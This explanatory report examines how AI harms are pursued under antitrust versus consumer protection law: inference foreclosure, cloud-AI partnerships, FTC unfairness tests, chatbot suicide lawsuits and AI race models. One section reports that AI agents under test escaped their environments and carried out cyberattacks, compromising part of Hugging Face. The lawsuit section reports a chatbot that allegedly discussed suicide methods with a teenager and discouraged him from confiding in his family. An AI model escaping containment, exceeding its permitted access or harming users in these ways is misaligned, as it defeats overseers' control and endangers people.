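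The US agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The example exceeds both limits. It would also have exceeded the 2010 HHI limit of 2,500, which the agencies dropped in 2023 when they returned to the earlier 1,800 (Quillian and Nabili 2025, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The heads of both agencies kept the 2023 guidelines after the change of administration, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. The companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors would soon enter the market.

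They can also dispute the market definition. If the same four firms together held a quarter of a wider market, the two merging firms would have shares of 5 and 3.75 percent. The merger would then add 37.5 points, and no presumption would apply.

### Foreclosure by price and by other means

Foreclosure means denying rivals the customers or inputs they need to compete. Halden did this through its prices. A supplier can also refuse to sell an input, or charge so much for it and so little for its own finished product that an efficient rival can't make a profit.

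The same result is possible without changing the price. Besanson and Celani (2026), in an essay with the same title as Besanson's paper, describe how this could happen with inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Most developers of AI applications buy inference through an API, which lets their software send requests to another company's model. If that company sells a competing application, it could answer rivals' requests more slowly, set tighter usage limits for them, or keep new features for itself. It could also program its own assistant to send users to its own services. Cutting rivals off completely may be less profitable, since weak rivals still pay for access and keep customers interested in the platform.

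Slower service is harder to prove than a tripled price. Outsiders can't see whose requests are served first, and the model's owner can attribute delays to a chip shortage or abuse prevention. The owner's own application may also be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same building as the model. Besanson and Celani therefore propose repeated tests that compare the owner's application with similar outside customers in the same region and on the same service tier. They would flag a gap in the slowest responses, or in refused requests, that stayed above about 15 percent over a rolling week with no documented reason.

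Such tests matter in cases like one from spring 2026, when developers reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse shortly before its successor appeared. Some suspected that the company had moved computing power to newer models, which Anthropic denied doing deliberately. Besanson treats the suspicion as an untested hypothesis, because ordinary capacity shortages would have looked the same from outside.

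### A formal model of the incentive

Besanson's paper analyzes when a provider that sells inference to rival applications, and also has its own application, would gain by serving those rivals badly. If the provider worsens the rivals' service, some of their users move to its application. But poor service also discourages rivals from buying access, so the provider loses API revenue.

The model makes these assumptions:

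- There is a single provider, and all the rivals are alike.
- An application's quality is a weighted average of the inference service it receives, with weight α, and the developer's own effort.
- Users choose by a logit rule, under which an application's share rises smoothly with its quality and falls with its price.
- The provider's costs rise with the square of the service quality it supplies.

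With those assumptions, the difference between the service the provider gives itself and the service it gives each rival is

gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η ÷ q] ÷ γ

Here m is the profit margin on the provider's own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. The price of access is p, ρ is the probability that a rival buys it, and η measures how strongly that probability responds to service quality. The quality that rivals receive is q, and γ sets the cost of quality. The first term in the brackets is the gain from winning rivals' users, and the second is the API revenue at risk.

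This example uses invented values. The provider's application has half the market, four rivals have a tenth each, and the remaining people use no application. Let α be 0.8, m 2, γ 1, ρ and η both 0.5, and p 0.224. The first term is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.48. The provider does best by giving rivals a quality of 0.2, which makes the second term 0.056 ÷ 0.2 = 0.28. The gap is 0.20, so the provider gives itself twice the quality it gives them. If the access price doubles while shares stay the same, the rivals' quality rises to about 0.30 and the gap halves.

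Cheap API access can be a warning sign, because a provider that earns little from its API loses little by neglecting the customers who use it. The gap in service also grows with the provider's margin on its own application and with how much quality depends on inference, but it shrinks if rivals would leave quickly. In a two-period version of the economic model, the provider treats developers well until they have built their products around its AI model, then lets the service decline.

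Besanson then estimates gaps for real companies on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. These numbers deserve little weight, because nobody had systematically measured the real gaps and Besanson chose several of the inputs by judgment, calling the results a comparative risk mapping. The published inputs also do not produce the Google figure. With α at 0.80, a margin of 0.40, twenty rivals and γ at 1, the first term cannot exceed 0.084 whatever Google's share is, and the second term can only reduce it. The estimated cost to society, between $35 billion and $95 billion a year, depends mainly on an assumed loss per user.

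The paper's least realistic assumption is that there is only one provider. In April 2026, three large providers sold inference to businesses. Many developers also use software that lets them switch between AI models, and the paper acknowledges that this weakens the incentive. An authority could use the paper's model to decide what to measure, but it would need those measurements before accusing anyone.

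### Safety and privacy as part of quality

Harm to competition can show up as a worse product at the same price. The European Commission's 2024 notice on market definition lists security and privacy protection among the aspects of quality that firms compete on. When the Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn in 2016, it treated privacy as something professional networks competed on. The same reasoning applies to safety if customers choose between AI assistants partly on how safe they are.

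Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two firms that adapt the same provider's AI model with their own data and sell the results to consumers. Policies that strengthened quality competition always helped consumers, whereas policies that strengthened price competition helped only when computing or data preparation was expensive, because lower prices also gave the firms less reason to improve their products. This result may not apply to safety, since firms gain from improving quality only if consumers can perceive it, and people rarely know how often an assistant gives dangerous advice.

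A fall in safety is evidence of competitive harm only if lost rivalry caused it. Solvig, the invented company discussed earlier, bought the only other good assistant in a small language and dismissed its safety testers. Suppose that 2 in every 100 medical answers were dangerous before the purchase and 6 were afterwards. Suppose also that Solvig sells an assistant in a neighboring language, where it has three strong competitors, and that dangerous answers there rose from 2 to 5 in 100 over the same period after a change of model. Most of the decline in the first language would then have happened anyway, and the merger might explain only 1 extra dangerous answer in 100.

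Documents can strengthen or weaken that inference. A memo attributing the decline to a faulty model update, for instance, would point to a safety case. The cause of the four additional dangerous answers makes no difference to an injured user, and a consumer or liability claim does not require anyone to divide them by cause.

### The company's defense

After the authority or plaintiff shows harm to rivalry, the company can try to justify what it did. In the United States, it offers a procompetitive reason, such as lower costs or a better product, and the other side may reply that a less restrictive method would have worked or that the harm outweighs the benefit. In EU dominance cases, this is called objective justification, and the company must show that its conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim or produced efficiencies that benefit consumers and outweigh the harm.

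Halden might argue that chips were scarce and that the new price reflected its costs. That explanation fails if other customers kept their old price and Halden's own assistant received all the chips it needed. Halden could also cite safety as a justification, but it would need evidence that the danger was real and that excluding the rival reduced it.

### Two inquiries into AI partnerships

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers raise most of these issues at once, because the cloud companies invest in developers, sell them computing power and compete with them. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes three of these partnerships. In January 2024, the agency had ordered the five companies involved to supply information, under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone.

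| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the developer reportedly promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff called this arrangement circular spending, because much of the investment returned to the investor as payment for computing. The cloud companies also received equity, shares of revenue and varying rights to be consulted or given preference. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

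The staff identified three risks to watch: the partnerships might leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it costly for the partners to change cloud suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about firms they compete with. There was some evidence for the first risk. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power.

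The staff did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal. They defined no antitrust market, measured no company's power in one and heard from no companies outside the partnerships, so their work covers only the conduct and the possible harm. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, was firmer in the agency's announcement, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners dissented in part. Ferguson became chairman a few days later.

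Britain's CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, so it first had to establish that something like a merger had occurred. UK law recognizes three levels of control over a company. Material influence is the ability to affect its commercial policy, de facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest is full legal control. A move from one level to the next can count as a merger. The CMA believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and it was too late to review that step. It therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

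The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had briefly hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. The CMA concluded from internal documents that Microsoft was influential but did not drive these events. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave on their own initiative.

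The authority then considered money, computing power and intellectual property. Microsoft was the largest investor, with over $13 billion committed, but it had no right to appoint a director. It had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, which allowed it to put considerable pressure on the company. It also held an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI had raised money elsewhere, made a deal with Apple and, in January 2025, won permission to get some computing power from other suppliers.

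On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction, and it said this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. It had originally worried about foreclosure, meaning that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers, but it did not rule on that question.

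The companies have since removed much of the exclusivity themselves. The table compares the terms in the CMA's decision with those Microsoft announced in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a milestone in the contracts.

| Term | March 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of OpenAI's models through its API | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Only on Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | On any cloud, though products normally appear first on Azure |
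| OpenAI's computing power | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity, with exceptions | First refusal ended; OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products run through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's investment | Over $13 billion invested | About 27 percent of the company | Remains a major shareholder |

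Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that the April change let OpenAI pursue deals with Microsoft's cloud rivals, such as Amazon. A complaint that rival clouds can't sell OpenAI's models now relies on an outdated contract. A complaint about Azure's head start, or about Microsoft's influence as a shareholder, would still concern current terms.

### Orders

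Fines punish and deter, but they do not by themselves restore competition in a market. Britain has the same 10 percent ceiling as the EU on fines for abuse of dominance. In the United States the agencies generally cannot fine a company in a civil monopolization case, so they ask a court to order changes.

The simplest change is to ban particular terms. An authority could forbid a cloud company from demanding exclusivity, which would have much the same effect as the amendment Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to in April 2026. The authority could check compliance fairly easily by looking for the clause in the contract.

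Access orders require a firm to supply rivals or let their products connect to its own. US courts are reluctant to make them, and the Supreme Court warned in *Trinko* (2004) against forcing firms to deal with competitors. An order that sets only the price will not help Halden's customers if Halden processes their requests last. The order would also have to cover speed, usage limits and features, and somebody would have to keep measuring them. Besanson and Celani propose regular audits, with penalties tied to the provider's revenue from inference.

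Divestiture requires a company to sell a business or a shareholding. It is a normal remedy for an unlawful merger, so Solvig could be ordered to sell the assistant it bought, though the dismissed testers might be hard to replace. Courts are more cautious when the company built the business itself. In September 2025 a US judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, even after finding that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. Separating a model provider from its applications would remove its reason to favor them, but Besanson considers this a last resort because it would also lose the savings from running them together.

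The same paper puts ordinary antitrust enforcement at five to ten years, longer than most AI companies have existed. Interim measures are temporary orders made before an investigation ends, meant for cases where rivals would not survive the wait. The European Commission can impose them only if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

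## Proving a product-risk case

Those who bring a product-risk case don't have to define a market or measure a company's share of it. Fixby, the invented start-up whose home-repair assistant told a customer to mix two cleaning products, can be liable even though it has only 3,000 subscribers. A monopolist that sells a safe assistant honestly is not liable under these laws, however it has treated its rivals.

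| Route | What the case must establish | Does it require an injury? | Who brings it in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | No | The FTC and the states |
| Unfairness | A substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | No, if injury is likely | The FTC, and states under their own laws |
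| Product liability | A defect that caused the claimant's injury | Yes | The injured person or the family |
| Safety regulation | A breach of a specific duty | No | Whoever the statute names |

### Deception

The FTC set out the elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it probably affects what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. If the company aims its product at children, the agency judges the claim by how an ordinary child in that age group would understand it.

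Regulators prove a product-risk case mostly by comparing a company's claim with the facts. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, a small company, of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when testing had shown it was 53 percent accurate on general text. The case did not depend on Workado's share of the market for such detectors.

Claims about safety are often too vague for this comparison. If Tern's owner told parents that it "takes safety seriously", the FTC would struggle to prove the statement false. If it told them that it tests every new model for dangerous dieting advice, the FTC could check that claim against the owner's test records. The claim need not be about danger, as the CMA's Copilot pricing case shows.

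The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also prohibits misleading consumers by leaving out information they need for an informed decision. Italy's AGCM applied this rule to a chatbot's false answers in June 2025, when it opened a case against DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly that its assistant could invent information. A short notice under the chat window described the text as AI-generated and for reference only, but someone could read that and still not realize that a medical answer might be made up.

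In January 2026 the AGCM announced that it had closed the case without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings about false answers, including in Italian. The AGCM can fine a company up to €10 million for breaking such commitments. Although the AGCM also enforces competition law, the case did not depend on DeepSeek having market power in Italy. The warnings do not necessarily make false answers rarer, so a company that gives them may still face an unfairness or liability claim.

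### The unfairness test

The unfairness test can apply to a dangerous product even if the company never lied about it. Under section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers" that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to ...". Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994, drawing on a policy statement that the FTC had sent to two senators in 1980.

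The 1980 statement explains how the agency reads each part. A substantial injury usually involves money, but unwarranted risks to health and safety also qualify. In one example, a company gave out free razor blades in a way that let small children get them. A small harm to many people can be enough, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. Speculative harm is not enough, and emotional distress ordinarily isn't either, though the statement allows exceptions in extreme cases. A teenager's sadness when a chatbot's personality changes would therefore probably not count, but a hospital admission would.

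The FTC has changed its position on how likely an injury must be. In 2024 it accused Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce product reviews, of unfairly giving customers the means to post fake ones. Two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency set aside the resulting order because the complaint had not met the legal requirements. A case that relies only on the possibility of misuse would be hard to bring before the present commission.

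When judging whether consumers could have avoided an injury, the FTC normally trusts them to compare products and reject the bad ones. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice, for example by withholding performance data or pressuring people who are seriously ill. In the statement, the FTC concedes that consumers could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test everything they buy, but it considers this too expensive to expect of them.

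The FTC applied this test to AI in its December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It alleged that the company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and that employees had then followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Rite Aid had not told shoppers about the system, so they could hardly avoid it. The company had bought the technology from others, so the case also shows that a business can be responsible for an AI product it did not develop.

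In 1980 the FTC gave up unethical conduct as a separate ground for finding a practice unfair, but its statement that year still allowed it to rest a finding on a clear public policy alone. Under the 1994 statute, the agency may use public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision, so it can't condemn a practice as unfair just because legislators have called for caution about AI.

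### A worked example

Suppose Tern's assistant has 10 million users and its dieting advice puts 1 in 100,000 of them in hospital each year, causing 100 serious injuries. A safeguard that checks answers about food and weight would prevent 80 of these injuries. It would cost $6 million a year and block some harmless answers, a loss to users of about $2.5 million.

The practice to judge is offering the assistant without the safeguard. If an average injury costs $200,000 in treatment and other harm, then:

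injury from leaving the safeguard out = 80 × $200,000 = $16 million

benefit of leaving it out = $6 million + $2.5 million = $8.5 million

The injury outweighs the benefit, but it would not if the average injury cost less than $106,250, so the two sides would probably argue about the average cost. The FTC does not have to express everything in dollars, but in its 1980 statement it committed to considering net effects, including the wider burdens of a remedy, such as weaker incentives to innovate.

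The FTC must also show that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm. The 80 preventable injuries in the table are the same as before, and only the people who suffer them change. The adults had read and understood a plain warning about dieting advice and carried on, while the children had received no warning.

| Who suffers the 80 injuries | Injuries that count | Their value | Benefit of leaving the safeguard out | Result |
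|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 children | 80 | $16 million | $8.5 million | Unfair |
| 80 adults | 0 | $0 | $8.5 million | Not unfair |
| 50 children and 30 adults | 50 | $10 million | $8.5 million | Unfair, narrowly |
| 40 children and 40 adults | 40 | $8 million | $8.5 million | Not unfair |

Real users are harder to divide into groups. A sentence on page nine of the terms of service would not make the injuries practically avoidable, and a warning may do little for a fourteen-year-old who already has an eating disorder. The owner might reply that parents could have chosen another messaging app. The FTC could answer that Tern puts its assistant in every chat window and that a child can't leave an app all her friends use. That answer resembles a market-power argument, but the FTC would need it only to show that the injuries were hard to avoid and would not have to prove that Tern dominates a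 market.

### Why the test mentions competition

A practice that injures some consumers may benefit others by lowering prices or helping new firms enter the market. The 1980 statement gives the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which makes choosing harder but may make the product cheaper. The clause about competition requires the FTC to consider such gains.

Under the clause, a company can argue that benefits to competition excuse an injury, but the FTC can't use harm to competition in place of an injury it has failed to prove. To challenge a practice for harming competition, the agency has to use Section 5's separate ban on unfair methods of competition.

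Suppose a small rival has 200,000 users and the same injury rate as Tern. It causes 2 serious injuries a year, and the safeguard would prevent 1.6 of them on average, a benefit worth $320,000. If the safeguard costs $6 million regardless of the number of users, the rival would pay $30 per user, compared with 60 cents for Tern. Requiring the safeguard would probably drive the rival out of business and leave Tern's users with one fewer alternative. The FTC would have to count both the cost and the lost competition against a finding of unfairness.

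That argument no longer holds if the rival can rent the same safeguard for 60 cents per user. The total cost would then be about $170,000 ($120,000 for the safeguard and about $50,000 for blocked answers), well below $320,000. Even if a small company wins on this point, it can still be liable for deception if it advertised its advice as safe, and injured users can still sue it.

### Defect and causation

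In most US states, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Manufacturing defects, where one item departs from the intended design, are uncommon in software because the copies are usually identical. Many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Others prefer, or also allow, a test based on how safe an ordinary consumer expects the product to be. A warning is defective if it leaves out a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions could have reduced.

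Tern's missing safeguard could serve as the alternative design, so the parents might use much of the same evidence as the FTC. But they would also have to prove what happened to their own child. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 Tern users go to hospital with an eating disorder each year, compared with 9 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use it. Across 10 million users, that is 100 extra patients a year, which could support an unfairness case. But on these figures, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the assistant caused any one patient's hospital stay, and a civil court normally requires more than 1 in 2. Chat records can raise that chance enough if they show a child asking about food, receiving dangerous instructions and following them the same week.

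The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of this easier for claimants. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if the company refuses. A court will also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but that may be difficult if its own engineers can't explain why the assistant gave a particular answer.

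### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

By September 2025, parents of teenagers who had died by suicide were suing OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. One of the parents, Megan Garcia, sued its developer and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died after months of conversations with the app's chatbots.

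In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle in January 2026. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. Because Garcia's case settled, no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death. The judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

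Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release the model ahead of a Google product. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury would have to decide whether those messages were an adequate safeguard or evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger and let the conversation continue.

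The allegation about Google concerns only the motive for releasing an unsafe product, so it does not make *Raine* a competition case. The family's claim under California's Unfair Competition Law does not make it one either, because that law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and does not require harm to a competitor.

States are suing as well. Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September 2026 for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). When the group of attorneys general filed its consumer protection suit in mid-October, Curi wrote that OpenAI faced a "litany" of lawsuits.

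### Duties that apply before any injury

A regulator enforcing a safety statute can compare a company's conduct with the statute's requirements without waiting for an injury. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate and attack their own models to find weaknesses, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can exceed that threshold with a small share of the market, or dominate the market for assistants without exceeding it by renting another company's model.

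In the United States, many of the specific duties come from the states. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Lennett reported after the state assembly passed the bill that it would give families a private right to sue, and the final law allows people injured by a violation to claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Parents suing under it can show that the operator lacked the required procedure, instead of having to show how the chatbot could have been designed better. By June 2026 at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026).

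### The FTC's orders to makers of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The recipients were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC included the start-up Character Technologies alongside Alphabet because both offered such chatbots.

The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land. The questions covered how they make money from users' attention, how they approve characters, what they test before and after release, how they enforce age limits and what they do with private conversations. The answers could help prove several elements discussed above. For instance, a company's test results would show what it knew about the risk, and its disclosures to parents would be relevant to both deception and avoidability.

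The FTC used the same study power for its chatbot study as for its inquiry into AI partnerships, so the power does not indicate whether the concern is market power or product risk. The FTC named two lawyers from its Bureau of Consumer Protection to lead the chatbot study, which is a better clue.

The FTC had still not published its findings nine months later. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, described the report as forthcoming and said the study would also inform the agency's enforcement strategy. Ferguson told them that the agency had chosen only a few companies so that changes in the industry would not make the report outdated.

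### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The investigation that the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 can lead to charges. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since reports of AI systems going rogue. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, CBS News noted. In one incident, models being tested by OpenAI compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Walker reports that the FTC was already investigating when OpenAI disclosed this incident in July, so the disclosure can't have started the investigation. The agency has not publicly identified a single trigger.

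A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI concerns potential consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), so it rests on the consumer half of Section 5. Ferguson has accused AI companies of spreading panic to win rules that would block smaller competitors, and has commented on antitrust exemptions for safety work, but those remarks do not change the inquiry's legal basis.

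The cyberattacks fit some parts of the unfairness test better than others. People whose data was stored on a hacked platform could not have avoided the harm, since they may never have used the AI model involved. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, and a break-in that a company contained within hours may have done the public little harm. Deception may be easier to prove if a developer advertised controls that, according to its own incident records, it did not have.

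*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, twelve days after its demands for documents. Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. It has said that more organizations will receive demands. These may include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because the FTC plans to request information from it, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC is using these demands to gather evidence, and they are not findings that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

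### Orders

Warnings are usually the cheapest remedy, and they suit cases like DeepSeek's, where the complaint is that users did not know about a risk. They suit Tern less well, because the people in danger include children, who may ignore a warning. An authority that orders a warning should check afterwards whether users read it and act on it.

**Design changes** deal with the danger itself. The FTC could order Tern's owner to install the safeguard, test it and submit to outside audits. An order that specifies one technical method may soon be out of date, while an order to keep the product "reasonably safe" may be too vague to enforce. The order could instead set a required result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers on a test the company does not control.

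**Withdrawal** removes a product from the market or from some uses. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security in its stores for five years. In 2021 the FTC also made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. The AI Office can seek withdrawal of general-purpose models in the EU. Withdrawal also removes a competitor, so under the unfairness test the FTC would have to ask whether a design change could prevent the injury at a lower cost.

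**Damages** compensate the people who were hurt and come mainly from private lawsuits. The FTC's power to recover money is limited. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route to federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. The agency can still seek refunds when a company has broken a trade rule, or after a full administrative case if the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally can't impose a penalty for a first violation of Section 5 itself. A company that breaks a final order faces a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The statute sets the maximum per violation at $10,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to more than $53,000 by 2025.

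A plaintiff who wins damages can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder in bankruptcy proceedings has offered $10 million for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories. A family with a claim against an insolvent developer may have to share a sum like that with other creditors and get a court order to preserve the conversations that would prove its case.

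## Why commentators confuse the two concerns

Commentators confuse the two concerns partly because the same companies, authorities and words appear in both kinds of case. A reader can clear up that confusion by asking which law is at issue. The rest is harder to clear up, because many people have serious arguments for believing that one concern causes the other.

### The same companies and authorities

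Between September and December 2025, Meta received an FTC order about companion chatbots, won the monopolization case the FTC had brought against it, and received an Italian order about WhatsApp. The first concerned product risk, and the other two concerned market power. A newspaper reader could easily remember all three as one long dispute between Meta and its regulators.

The same companies attract both concerns partly because AI is expensive at every stage before the finished product. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. According to its sources from 2023, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the AI chip business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and also sell their own assistants. A user harmed by bad advice from one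 of those assistants is therefore complaining about a company that others already accuse of dominating a different market.

The FTC appears in both debates because it enforces both the competition and consumer protection halves of Section 5. Narechania and Sitaraman cite work on its powers to regulate AI systems, and separately cite its staff as one of the few official voices on competition in AI. They also suggest that agencies could adopt some remedies for concentrated markets by writing rules under existing law, and they cite an article urging the FTC to regulate AI under Section 5. The agency's choice of half would matter a great deal, because its express power to write trade rules covers only the consumer protection half. In August 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts, holding that the agency had no authority to make such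 a rule under the competition half.

### Words with two meanings

The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* describes a project to "break the concentrations of power in artificial intelligence". The institute campaigns against monopolies, and by "power" it means companies' power over markets. It wants rules on non-discrimination and interoperability like those that governments once imposed on railroads. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the word differently in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He calls extremely capable systems "powerful AI" and fears that governments or companies could use them for a "surprise seizure of power". Neither of these uses implies market power, since a start-up with no customers could build powerful AI and an army could seize power without selling anything.

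The word "harm" also causes confusion. Narechania and Sitaraman call biased or false output a "conduct harm" to distinguish it from problems of market structure. An antitrust lawyer might read the phrase as almost the opposite, because "conduct" in a monopolization case usually means what a dominant firm did to its rivals.

Calling competition a "race" implies a judgment about it. Felstead writes that AI companies are in a "furious race" and fears a race to the bottom on safety. But a competition authority usually sees several firms hurrying to release better products as a sign of a healthy market.

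### The claim that rivalry makes AI unsafe

Felstead accepts that developers may profit from safety if customers or regulators demand it, but he thinks fierce competition can distort the calculation. He quotes Askell and colleagues (2019), who describe the race to the bottom as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they were all careful, but each believes it gains by being less careful than the others. Requests to relax antitrust law so that rivals can work together on safety are based on the same argument.

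The best-known formal version is a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, under these rules:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
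- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping them.

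The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning, instead of watching another team win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e ÷ µ. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε ÷ n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

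s = µ ÷ (e × n)

risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

When µ and the enmity e are both 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

Information changes the results. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
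|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
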